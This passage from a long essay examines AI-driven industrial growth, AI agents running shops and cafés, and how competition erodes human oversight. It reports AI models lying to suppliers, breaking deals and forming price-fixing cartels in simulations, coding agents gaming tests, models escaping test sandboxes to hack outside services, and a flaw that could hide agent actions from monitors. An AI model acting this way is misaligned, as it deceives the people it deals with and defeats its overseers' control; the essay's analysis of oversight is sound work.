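Physical limits would hardly affect the first few doublings of output but could well prevent the last. Oil would run short first. Binder estimates that building four times today's stock of equipment and structures would use up most of the remaining oil. There is much more coal, but burning it would be catastrophic for the climate. Using projected 2030 costs, he calculates that an economy would double in 1.4 years on nuclear power and in 1.5 years on solar panels with four hours of battery storage. Binder agreed with a reader who objected that four hours is nowhere near enough, so the solar doubling time is too short.

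Solar power also needs land. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the world now uses 18 terawatts (trillion watts) of energy and that covering all its land with solar power could supply at most about 6,000 terawatts, or 330 times as much. Binder's basic model keeps today's production methods, so a thousandfold rise in output would take a thousand times the energy. Such an economy would run out of land between its eighth and ninth doublings, and it would have displaced every farm and city long before then.

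Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a higher limit, a 3,000-fold rise in energy from solar power on Earth. That would require capturing more than a quarter of the sunlight that reaches the planet, so panels would have to cover the oceans too. Electric machines would help because they waste less energy than engines and furnaces that burn fuel. But the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy, so they have limited room for savings.

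Nuclear power would save land but heat the planet, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Producing 18,000 terawatts would release about 35 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly nine times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. By a simple calculation, the Earth would have to be about 10°C hotter to radiate that heat away. Solar panels add much less heat, since the ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight anyway. Factories in space would avoid the problem, but Binder's tables do not include them.

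Heat and land would probably stop a thousandfold expansion on Earth with today's methods, but they would not stop a tenfold one, which would need about 3 percent of the solar energy available on land and could happen within a decade or so. *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) draws a broader conclusion than these numbers support. It argues that limits of this kind rule out explosive growth altogether, since efficiency gains lead people to use more energy rather than less.

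### Minerals

Miners have dug up about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use. An economy ten times as large, built the same way, would need more than 5 billion tonnes, about as much as geologists think exists in usable deposits. The remaining ore would be close to the point where copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock and extraction takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium makes up 8 percent of the Earth's crust and can replace copper in most wiring. The cables are thicker but weigh about half as much.

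Even iron could run short. Mines produce 2.5 billion tonnes of ore a year, and at a thousand times that pace, the world's resources of more than 800 billion tonnes would last at least about four months. Binder describes iron as unconstrained "at any plausible scaling factor", but his estimates stop at a tenfold economy. Once the known ores ran out, machines would have to process poorer rock, which takes more equipment and energy. His article claims that there are enough minerals for economies far larger than today's, which is well supported for the first three or four doublings but largely untested for the rest.

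This would not surprise him, since he expects technology to stay fixed for only a few doublings at most. By then AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones, and they might find substitutes, use less material or move production into space. He may be right, but the case for a thousandfold rise then depends on inventions that nobody has made, whereas the case for the first tenfold rise requires only machines that can do existing jobs.

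### Who would want a thousand times as much

One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked why human demand would not limit growth, since somebody would have to buy a car every other day. If physical output grew a thousandfold, it would be nearly a hundred times what Binder thinks everyone would need to live like a wealthy American. Some of it might go to mansions and private aircraft, but ordinary household demand cannot easily account for the rest.

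Other commenters answered that there is no natural limit to an arms race or to a project to remake the world for an ideology or religion. An owner might also keep reinvesting because her rivals do. The first reader accepted that such things could happen but did not see them as the normal continuation of today's economy. This seems fair. Output could rise tenfold because people want better homes and more comfortable lives. A thousandfold rise would probably need governments, very rich owners or AI systems to pursue production for some other reason, and it would be harder to say that it served the public.

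### Signs that it had begun

Employment would be a misleading guide to whether an industrial explosion had started. Binder expects factories to hire more people and investors to bid up the price of machinery while the boom builds, so a real explosion could at first look like good news for manufacturing workers. Rapid growth in the number of humanoid robots would not be enough evidence either, as long as people assemble them and few of the robots do useful work.

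A better sign would be machinery and metal production doubling within a year or two, and then doubling again, while the hours people worked in those industries stopped rising. Electricity output would follow a few years later. Metals and machinery matter more than consumer goods because machines need them to make more machines. American manufacturing output is still below its 2007 peak, so the national figures show no such growth yet. It could appear much earlier in one place, such as an industrial park where robots built the next robot factory and got it running without anyone having to hire more people.

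## Can AI systems do the work of executives?

Binder's growth rates depend on the assumption that machines can both work in factories and manage them. Executives forecast what customers will want, decide where a firm's money goes, negotiate, hire and dismiss people, and answer to a board or a court when things go wrong. An AI system might do one of these tasks well and another badly.

Nobody has yet put an AI system in charge of a large company, so the most direct evidence comes from very small businesses that AI systems have run since 2025, including office vending machines, a shop and a café. The AI systems' mistakes cost small amounts of real money.

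### From an office fridge to a shop

In early 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, opened a shop in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. A version of Claude nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. People from Andon Labs filled the fridge and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesaler.

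The trial lasted a month, according to Futurism, and lost money. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business. Near the end, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee and told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer.

A second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used newer versions of Claude and added machines in New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and browse suppliers' websites. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools at the same time, and its staff were tiring of haggling for discounts, so the trial cannot show how much Claudius's judgment improved. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal talked their machine into giving away its entire stock. It went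 bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's other agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in.

In April 2026 the company opened a real shop, Andon Market, in an expensive part of San Francisco. Luna, another agent based on Claude, received $100,000, a company credit card and two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chooses the products and prices, and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the chief executive.

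The shop had lost about $13,000 by late April, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Luna calculated that it needed about $500 a day to break even. That estimate seems optimistic if it refers to sales, because rent is about $250 a day and the other half would have to cover both stock and wages. In September a reporter found no customers there, and t3n's *KI-Agentin als Chefin* (2026) also reported continuing losses.

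Andon Labs also gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) presents this as a success. Distill Intelligence, which tracks news about the company, puts Mona's sales at 44,000 kronor, or less than $5,000. The café had to pay for coffee, staff and rent out of that revenue.

None of these trials included a matching business run by a human manager. New shops often lose money in their first months, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except to advertise the start-up behind it. A human manager with the same lease and brief might have lost money too.

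### Forecasting demand and spending money

Claudius was bad at judging what it could sell at a profit. A customer offered it $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which would have cost $15 online, but it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had it for free. When customers became keen on tungsten cubes, it bought a large number and sold them for less than it had paid.

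In the second phase, Anthropic's most effective fix was a mundane rule that Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Anthropic compared this to the way bureaucracy stores an organisation's experience. The improvement suggests that some failures came from how people had set up the job, and that a firm could fix them without waiting for a more capable model.

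Luna, a newer system with more freedom, still ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for busy weekend hours. Backlund, one of Andon Labs' founders, said Luna could do each task in running a shop but might lack something more strategic.

These agents also controlled less money than a reader of the headlines might think. Claudius had no way to make payments in the second phase, so a person had to approve every purchase. Luna could spend $100,000, but the founders had already signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, which totals $270,000, nearly three times Luna's budget. Luna decided what to stock after people had chosen the business, the city and the building.

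An executive who allocates capital mostly makes decisions whose results take years to judge. If the motor group buys a copper mine, it may take ten years to learn whether the price was right, and by then the market will have changed. A shopkeeper finds out within weeks that nobody wants the candles. An AI system's success at selling candles would therefore be weak evidence that it could decide whether to buy a mine, and so far attempts at running shops with AI have gone badly.

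### Negotiating

Claudius was easy to persuade. It gave a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. When one of them questioned this, it announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects the cause was Claude's training, which had made it eager to help people, whereas a negotiator must sometimes refuse them.

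In the second phase, an engineer proposed a contract that would fix a January price for onions, with one side paying the other any difference from the market price. Claudius was ready to sign, and another employee had to point out that American law has banned such onion contracts since 1958.

Newer models can be much tougher, at least in simulations. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, an AI system runs an imaginary vending machine business. The second version lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model's score is its average over five runs.

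In a competitive test in mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 ran rival simulated vending machines on the same street and could email one another under false names. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers. Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs, according to Distill Intelligence.

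Real companies can face heavy fines for fixing prices, and a supplier who discovers a lie may stop delivering. But an owner who looked only at the final balance would conclude that Opus 5 was the best manager of the three. Judging a manager only by results can miss such risks, even in a business simple enough for outsiders to read the emails.

The scores show rapid progress but are weaker evidence of how the models compare with people. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, reports that leading models earned thousands of dollars in the original version of Vending-Bench, against a human baseline of $844. That baseline is a single figure from a simpler simulation, and it does not show what an experienced shopkeeper would earn. Andon Labs has estimated that, without competitors, a good strategy could make about $63,000 in a year in the second version. The winner of the 2026 test made less than a fifth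 of that, though price competition would have held down anybody's earnings.

The models were beating the human baseline in simulation while Claudius was losing money in an office. Customers in the office invented reasons why they should get a tungsten cube for free, which simulated customers do not do.

### Hiring, firing and supervising

AI agents have gone furthest with routine personnel work. When the café needed a barista, its lead agent advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). Luna found decorators online, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. Luna did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI system. It told one applicant that it had no face after the applicant apologised for being unable to see it because the camera was off.

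In August 2026 Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written a policy for such cases but forgotten it, and acted only after a reminder. Many human managers would have dismissed the employee sooner. The forgetting is more worrying, because a manager who applies the rules only when reminded can easily treat two employees differently. Even so, t3n reports that the staff are satisfied with Luna as their manager.

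Anthropic also tried having one AI system supervise another. It gave Claudius an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to set targets and stop the discounts. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Seymour approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, which cost the business more per sale than a discount would have. In one message it demanded $15,000 in revenue for the quarter, noted that the business had made $2,649.20, and miscalculated the remaining gap by about $64. On some nights the two agents stopped discussing business and congratulated each other for hours on their "eternal transcendence".

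Anthropic thought the business might have started making money despite its AI chief executive. The chief executive ran on the same underlying model as the agent it managed, so it shared most of that agent's blind spots. A third agent, which designed and sold printed clothing, was more useful because it had a separate job.

### Answering for decisions

Luna told Sherwood News that it was responsible for Andon Market's success or failure. But Andon Labs legally employs the shop's staff, and when Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the pay. If the business fails, the landlord will pursue Andon Labs. An AI system can explain and correct a decision, but it has no savings or career to lose, so someone else has to bear the consequences.

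A few organisations have nevertheless given AI systems senior titles. In 2022 NetDragon, a Chinese games company, appointed a program called Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of a subsidiary, and described it partly as an analytical tool to support decisions.

Kazakhstan has gone further on paper. Its state investment fund, Samruk-Kazyna, owns many of the country's largest companies, including oil, mining and railway companies. In *First in the Region* (2025), Samruk-Kazyna announced that an AI system called SKAI had become an independent voting member of its board of directors. What SKAI does on the board is a separate question from whether company law can recognise it as a director.

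Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* records that SKAI joined the board on 26 September 2025 and took part in six of its seven meetings in the rest of the year. The board decides by simple majority. By the end of the year it had seven human members, so SKAI's vote could change a result only if they split four to three. SKAI does not sit on the audit committee or the committee for appointments and pay.

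Other official descriptions of SKAI are more modest than the announcement. A draft prospectus for the state railway, HKEXnews' *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, describes SKAI as an additional member on a pilot basis. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists four independent directors, all human. The government appoints the board and can dismiss its members early, and the prime minister chairs it.

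SKAI's daily work is research on regulations, the fund's investments and every board decision since 2008. The fund's descriptions of this work do not report how SKAI has voted. It could still have more influence than its one vote in eight suggests, because directors who rely on it to explain past board decisions may reach the conclusion its summary supports. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* sets a target of up to 70 percent of decisions taken with AI support within two years, where "support" could mean anything from checking spelling to choosing investments.

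### Research at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies' own research comes closest to being a large organisation in which AI systems direct work. In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The estimate was 26 percent in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Also in September, OpenAI announced in "Research acceleration" that it had built an automated research intern, able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

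A research project leader, like a middle manager, divides up the work, assigns it and decides what to try next. In 2025, after Claudius's losses, Anthropic said AI middle managers were plausible in the near future, because an AI system would only have to match human performance at a lower cost. If the index is roughly right, it supports that prediction.

The index measures a share of the work, which may be very different from a share of the important decisions. Claude could direct a quarter of a company's projects while a few people decided which projects to fund, how much computing to buy and when to release a model. OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities. Both measures are self-reported by companies that sell these systems, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Software research also suits AI systems unusually well because they can often test an idea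 within hours, while the manager of a steelworks has to wait longer.

### Copying a good manager

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that comparing one AI manager with one human, as this section has done so far, misses the main difference. In *What will automated firms look like?* (2025) and the essay behind it, he argues that an automated firm would have advantages that do not depend on how intelligent any single system is. Its managers would be digital, so the firm could copy them, merge what they had learned and give them more computing power. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) quotes his complaint that "everyone is sleeping on the collective advantages" of AI systems.

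Suppose the motor group has one outstanding plant manager and is about to open thirty plants. If the manager is human, the group can put her in charge of one plant and hope that she trains a few other managers well. Copies of an AI manager can start at all thirty plants at once, with the same skills and knowledge of the firm. The group can also afford to spend far more on training the AI, because thirty plants share the cost.

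The copies would then learn different things. One might discover that a supplier always delivers late, and another might find a better way to schedule repairs. Human managers pass on such lessons through meetings, manuals and job changes, but much gets lost. The group could instead train the next version of the manager on the records of all thirty plants. For routine decisions, it could also distil that version, which means training a smaller, cheaper system to imitate it.

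Scaling matters most for a company's top executives. A human chief executive has only so many hours in a day, whatever the company pays her. Before bidding on the copper mine, an AI system could work through many possible futures, using a thousand times as much computing as it would for an ordinary purchase. Patel imagines copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive replacing the company's middle managers, so that one strategy would guide every decision. Such a company might also copy itself whole, and investors could back the versions that did best.

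This argument is a good reason to think that automated management could spread very quickly once it worked. It is a weaker reason to think that it will work soon, because a firm first needs a manager worth copying. Thirty copies of Claudius would all have given away drinks, as the original did. Copies also fail together, as Seymour Cash and Claudius did on a small scale, and Anthropic warned that similar models going wrong for similar reasons could set off cascades of failures. Thirty human managers choosing suppliers separately would probably not all pick one that is about to collapse, but thirty copies might. Merging experience carries a related risk. If a plant prospered by luck, the next version of the manager would repeat that plant's habits everywhere.

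Copies also have an advantage for the owner. If she finds that one manager has been cutting corners on safety, she can correct all thirty with a single change, and she can test that change at one plant first, using the other twenty-nine for comparison. No company can do this with human managers. But she has to notice the problem first, which is harder when all thirty managers are identical and none behaves differently from the rest.

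### Keeping the title

AI systems could take over most executive work without any executive losing her job. Many executives are entrenched, which means they can keep their posts even if someone else would do the work better. Founders often entrench themselves with shares that carry extra votes. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and each of hers carries ten votes while the others carry one, she has 100 votes against 90. She can then elect the board that is supposed to supervise her. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares of this kind.

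Executives without such shares can instead suggest friends as directors, decide what the board gets to read, and make themselves the only ones who understand an important deal. Control of the proxy votes can be enough, as it was for the managers of the Pennsylvania Railroad.

The founder of a haulage company might start by asking an AI system where to build new depots. At first it drafts three plans, and she studies the traffic figures and picks one. The plans turn out well, so she begins to read only the summaries. A year later she approves whichever plan the system recommends, since the two she rejected would also have made money. When a director asks why the company is moving into cold storage, the system writes her answer. She still has the title, the salary and the votes, but she now resembles the chief executives in the story about failing sensors.

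She can also still refuse a plan, replace the system, change its instructions or sell the company. Such powers have already mattered in the trials. During a vote on a name for the AI chief executive, staff persuaded Claudius that a colleague named Mihir had won election as chief executive. The people running the project overruled Claudius and gave the job to Seymour. They could do so because they saw the mistake at once and did not depend on Claudius for income or information.

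The founder's position is weaker in both respects. She can veto a bad depot only if it looks bad to her, and after five years of reading summaries she may no longer know what a good depot looks like. The managers who could have told her may have left. If she replaced the system, she would have to trust another one that she is no better able to judge. She still controls aims that need little expertise, such as a rule against closing depots in small towns, provided the system follows the rule and reports to her when it becomes expensive.

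Entrenchment could weaken or strengthen human control. Nobody can dismiss this founder, so she can hand every decision to AI systems and stop working, or keep human depot managers and accept lower profits as long as the company survives. A hired chief executive has less freedom to keep human managers, because a board that sees competitors deciding faster may question the value of waiting for her.

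## Does competition push people out of decisions?

A board that believes it loses business by waiting for its human chief executive has a reason to stop waiting, even if it doesn't believe that machines decide better. Its competitors can reason the same way, so every firm may end up with fewer people involved in its decisions than its owners wanted. The directors in Critch's scenario gave up their regular meetings with an AI chief executive for this reason.

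How strongly competition pushes people out of decisions depends on what human review costs and who pays for the mistakes reviewers would have caught. Finance and software companies already have to choose whether to keep human review, because their machines act faster than people can follow.

### A game between two firms

Suppose the motor group has one competitor, and people at both firms check every large order before accepting it. Each firm earns $10 million a year. A firm that stopped checking could answer customers at once and would take $4 million of profit from its slower rival. It would also lose $2 million on bad orders that a person would have refused. The table gives each firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars, with the group's first.

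| | Rival keeps checking | Rival stops checking |
|---|---|---|
| **Group keeps checking** | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| **Group stops checking** | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

If the rival keeps checking, the group earns 12 if it stops checking and 10 if it continues. If the rival stops, the group earns 8 if it stops too and 6 if it continues. The group therefore earns 2 more by stopping in either case, and the rival faces the same figures. So both stop and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept checking. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when both owners understand it perfectly.

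The group will keep its checks if the mistakes it would have to pay for cost more than the business it would win by moving faster. Suppose courts made firms compensate customers, so that mistakes cost $5 million. A firm that stopped checking alone would then earn $9 million, less than if it kept checking, so both firms would keep checking. Quicker checks would have the same effect. If a check took an hour and skipping it won only $1 million of business, a firm that stopped alone would again earn $9 million.

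Mistakes that harm outsiders are a different problem. If bad orders polluted a river and the firms paid nothing for it, both would earn at least as much without checks as with them. The two firms would then have no reason to agree to restore the checks, and the people living by the river would need a law to protect them.

### What oversight costs a growing firm

When firms reinvest most of what they make, the effect of a delay also compounds. The table compares firms that start at the same size and differ only in how much human oversight slows their growth.

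| Time to double | Growth in ten years | Size after ten years, compared with the fastest firm | Years until it is half the fastest firm's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,024-fold | 100% | never |
| 1.01 years (1% slower) | 956-fold | 93% | 101 |
| 1.1 years (10% slower) | 545-fold | 53% | 11 |
| 2 years | 32-fold | 3% | 2 |

When firms compete on growth, human oversight puts a firm at a serious disadvantage only if it causes long delays. If a board delayed each year's expansion by three or four days, about one percent of the year, its firm would still be almost as large as its fastest rival after a decade. If the board read every contract and so doubled the time everything took, the firm would by then be too small to matter much.

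A delay of a few days slows growth more as machines speed up. People would not read any faster, so if the fastest firm doubled every four months, the same four days would slow growth by about 3 percent. The board would have to review a smaller share of decisions, or set general policies and leave individual cases to machines.

An occasional stop sets a firm back much less than permanently slower growth does. A firm that doubles every year but stops growing for two weeks ends up about 2.6 percent smaller than it would have been, and that percentage does not increase afterwards.

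In these sums, a slightly smaller firm is slightly less influential, which is not always right. A bank choosing an AI model may buy the best one, so a company a month behind could lose the whole contract.

### Trading at machine speed

If a person has to approve each share purchase, the price will often have moved by the time they do. Trading firms therefore let programs place the orders, while people choose the programs and set their limits.

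On 6 May 2010 this arrangement contributed to the flash crash, in which the Dow Jones share index fell 1,000 points in minutes. At 2:32 that afternoon, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 contracts that tracked the American stock market, worth about $4.1 billion according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The program aimed to make its sales equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", in the words of the official report that Mother Jones (2010) quotes.

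High-speed traders bought the contracts at first, then began selling them heavily about ten minutes later. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) explains that this raised the trading volume, which made the program sell even faster. People had chosen the 9 percent rule, but nobody had decided to sell faster as the market fell.

Two years later Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. It had incorrectly installed new code in the system that sent its orders to the exchanges, which activated a defective function that Knight no longer used but had never removed. The system could not tell when it had filled an order. According to the SEC, the American securities regulator, it sent more than 4 million orders, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute, so if a manager had needed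 five minutes to find the fault, the firm would have lost $50 million in that time. Finextra reports that a group of investors saved the firm from bankruptcy.

In both cases, machines acted faster than people could step in, but this does not show that a careful person would have made these decisions if competition had been weaker. Knight's loss from its own mistake was nearly 40 times the $12 million it later paid the SEC. Knight bore that loss itself, so it had a strong reason to be careful, but liability works only if a firm sees the risk coming.

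Regulators make firms limit what trading programs can do and hold someone responsible for those limits, rather than trying to put people back into each trade. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the rule that Knight broke requires controls against mistaken orders, duplicate orders and orders above set financial limits. The chief executive also has to certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's certificate for 2012 did not certify that they complied, according to Finance Magnates, and the firm kept trading until the accident.

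Circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices fall too fast, have a better record. During the flash crash, an automatic safeguard halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Under today's rules, a 7 percent fall in the main American index normally halts the whole stock market for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020. A 15-minute halt gives people time to reconsider their decisions, unlike a five-second one. Traders don't lose business to faster rivals during a halt, because the rivals have to stop too.

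American law similarly requires at least two pilots on an airliner, although the autopilot does most of the flying, so no airline can undercut the others by flying with only one.

### Code that nobody reads

Software companies have no such rule. Traditionally, a second programmer reads each change before it goes into the software, but AI systems now write changes faster than people can read them.

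*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its technology chief told engineers to each double their number of accepted code changes within a year. They reached the target in April 2026, with 2.3 times as many accepted changes per engineer as in early 2025. By then, AI tools were writing about 90 percent of the changes. The total number of changes had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that received automated review rose from 19 to 84 percent.

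People reviewed more changes even though the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 changes at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number people reviewed more than doubled, from 89 to about 211, while the number that no person checked grew ninefold, from 11 to about 99. Many of the reviews were brief, and the share of changes on which a reviewer wrote any comment fell from 39 to 21 percent.

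The company did not have to reverse a larger share of its changes, but that measure misses faults that take months to appear and doesn't show whether the remaining human reviews catch much. This was a single company with no limit on its AI budget, and He and his co-authors did not study its competitors. The immediate pressure came from its own management. But a target that counts changes and ignores review has much the same effect as a fast competitor, because an engineer who spends an afternoon reading a colleague's code falls behind.

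Some teams no longer require people to review changes. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product at OpenAI for which AI agents wrote all of the roughly one million lines of code. Engineers may review changes but do not have to, because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo adds that this would be irresponsible in a team that produced less. The product was also a trial version used mainly inside OpenAI, where a fault does limited harm. If the motor group bought the wrong copper mine, the mistake would be expensive to correct.

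StrongDM took the same step with riskier software. The company sells software that controls who can access a business's computer systems, and three of its engineers work under the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans". McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, admits that the AI agents cheated early on, passing narrow tests with code that just returned "true". The team then described what real users would want to do, hid these descriptions from the agents, and had AI systems judge how often the software would satisfy the user. People still decide what counts as working software.

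This way of avoiding human review is expensive. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, puts that at $20,000 a month and finds the method much less interesting at that price. The team also started from a hunch about what was possible, so its example is little evidence that competition forces anyone to do the same. Willison does see how competition might have that effect, since a competitor with AI agents could copy a new feature in a few hours.

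Accidents can lead firms to bring back human review. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports, citing the Financial Times, that after several outages in early 2026, Amazon required junior engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing such a rule and says that only one of the outages involved an AI tool. Yet after an earlier outage in its cloud business, Amazon started requiring a second person's review before anyone gets access to live systems. It blamed that outage on badly configured permissions, which it said could have caused the same problem without AI.

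Checks that take little time or effort seem to stay in use even when there hasn't been an accident. OpenAI has an automated reviewer examine every change to its code. The company chose to let the reviewer miss some faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that engineers would bypass anything "slow, noisy, or cumbersome".

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped this promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the reasoning of the two motor firms, because Anthropic's caution now depended on its lead over rivals.

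The following summer, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work anyway. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security work brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Anthropic, whose own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

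OpenAI's new rules give people a defined role in stopping its systems. Automated monitors look for behaviour such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards, and alert staff to the most serious cases. If the staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so a slow decision interrupts work instead of letting the danger continue. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the activity it watches. If oversight made everything take 20 percent longer, a firm that would otherwise double in size every year would grow about 320-fold in ten years instead of 1,024-fold. OpenAI's actual slowdown should be smaller, because this kind of computing is only one of its costs.

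The company paused research again after 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. Giving up a release is stronger evidence than pausing research, since customers can buy from a competitor in the meantime.

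Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI announced the resumption only on 23 October. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models using stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access. This restriction may matter more than the pause did, because it puts OpenAI at a continuing disadvantage that a rival could avoid.

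So a leading company can pause during intense competition and remain a leader. But OpenAI paused after accidents, chose when to resume, and kept other research going. If a firm that doubles in size every year stopped completely for 25 days, the combined length of the two pauses, it would be less than 5 percent smaller than if it had kept going. Nobody has yet seen whether an AI company would accept a delay of a year.

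### What has kept people in decisions

Rules that bind every competitor have worked best. Rules requiring trading halts and two-pilot crews have lasted for years in competitive industries because no single firm can gain by ignoring them. They also cover rare events or a fixed number of jobs, so their cost does not grow with every decision a machine makes.

A small number of firms could in principle reach the same result by agreement. In the two-firm example, a firm that stops checking gains $2 million in the first year. If its rival then stops too, the first firm loses $2 million in every later year, so a patient owner would keep checking. This requires each firm to see what the other is doing. With fifty competitors, a single careless firm could stop checking unnoticed and start pushing the others to stop too.

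Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and the leaders of two of them say they want the industry to coordinate its pace. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for this in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Checking such promises would be hard. The research groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A rival company would find it even harder to know how closely OpenAI monitors its AI systems.

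Liability has a weaker record, partly because firms can avoid it. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that software companies still use contracts that disclaim responsibility for faults, even if no person has read the code. If StrongDM's software let an attacker into a customer's systems, it is unclear whether StrongDM, its engineers or the maker of the AI model would have to pay. Under such contracts, a software company may keep most of the gain from skipping review while its customers bear much of the risk.

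Visible accidents have led to quick changes at OpenAI and possibly at Amazon, but only after the damage was done. Reacting to accidents also doesn't address harm that builds up without an obvious failure, such as software that becomes a little harder to repair each month.

On this evidence, the motor group's board would probably still decide whether to buy copper mines, because such purchases are rare and expensive to reverse, and a few days' delay hardly matters. People would be much more likely to stop making the thousands of daily choices about suppliers, designs and delivery dates, where delay does more harm than most mistakes. Those daily choices might still determine whether the board buys a mine. If the machines had already signed contracts for more copper than anyone else could supply, the board would have little choice but to buy it.

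## Can people oversee decisions they cannot follow?

The motor group could keep staff to check the thousands of choices its machines make every day about suppliers, designs and delivery dates. The staff could meaningfully oversee these choices only if they had the information, time, competence and authority to change a decision. For example, an inspector might see that a contract is bad but have the authority only to comment on it, or might have the authority to cancel it but only eight seconds to read it.

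Organisations often require human oversight without making sure that these conditions hold. Ben Green (2021) reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that people are largely unable to do what the policies require, and that having a human reviewer can make a faulty system look safer than it is.

### What growth does to the four conditions

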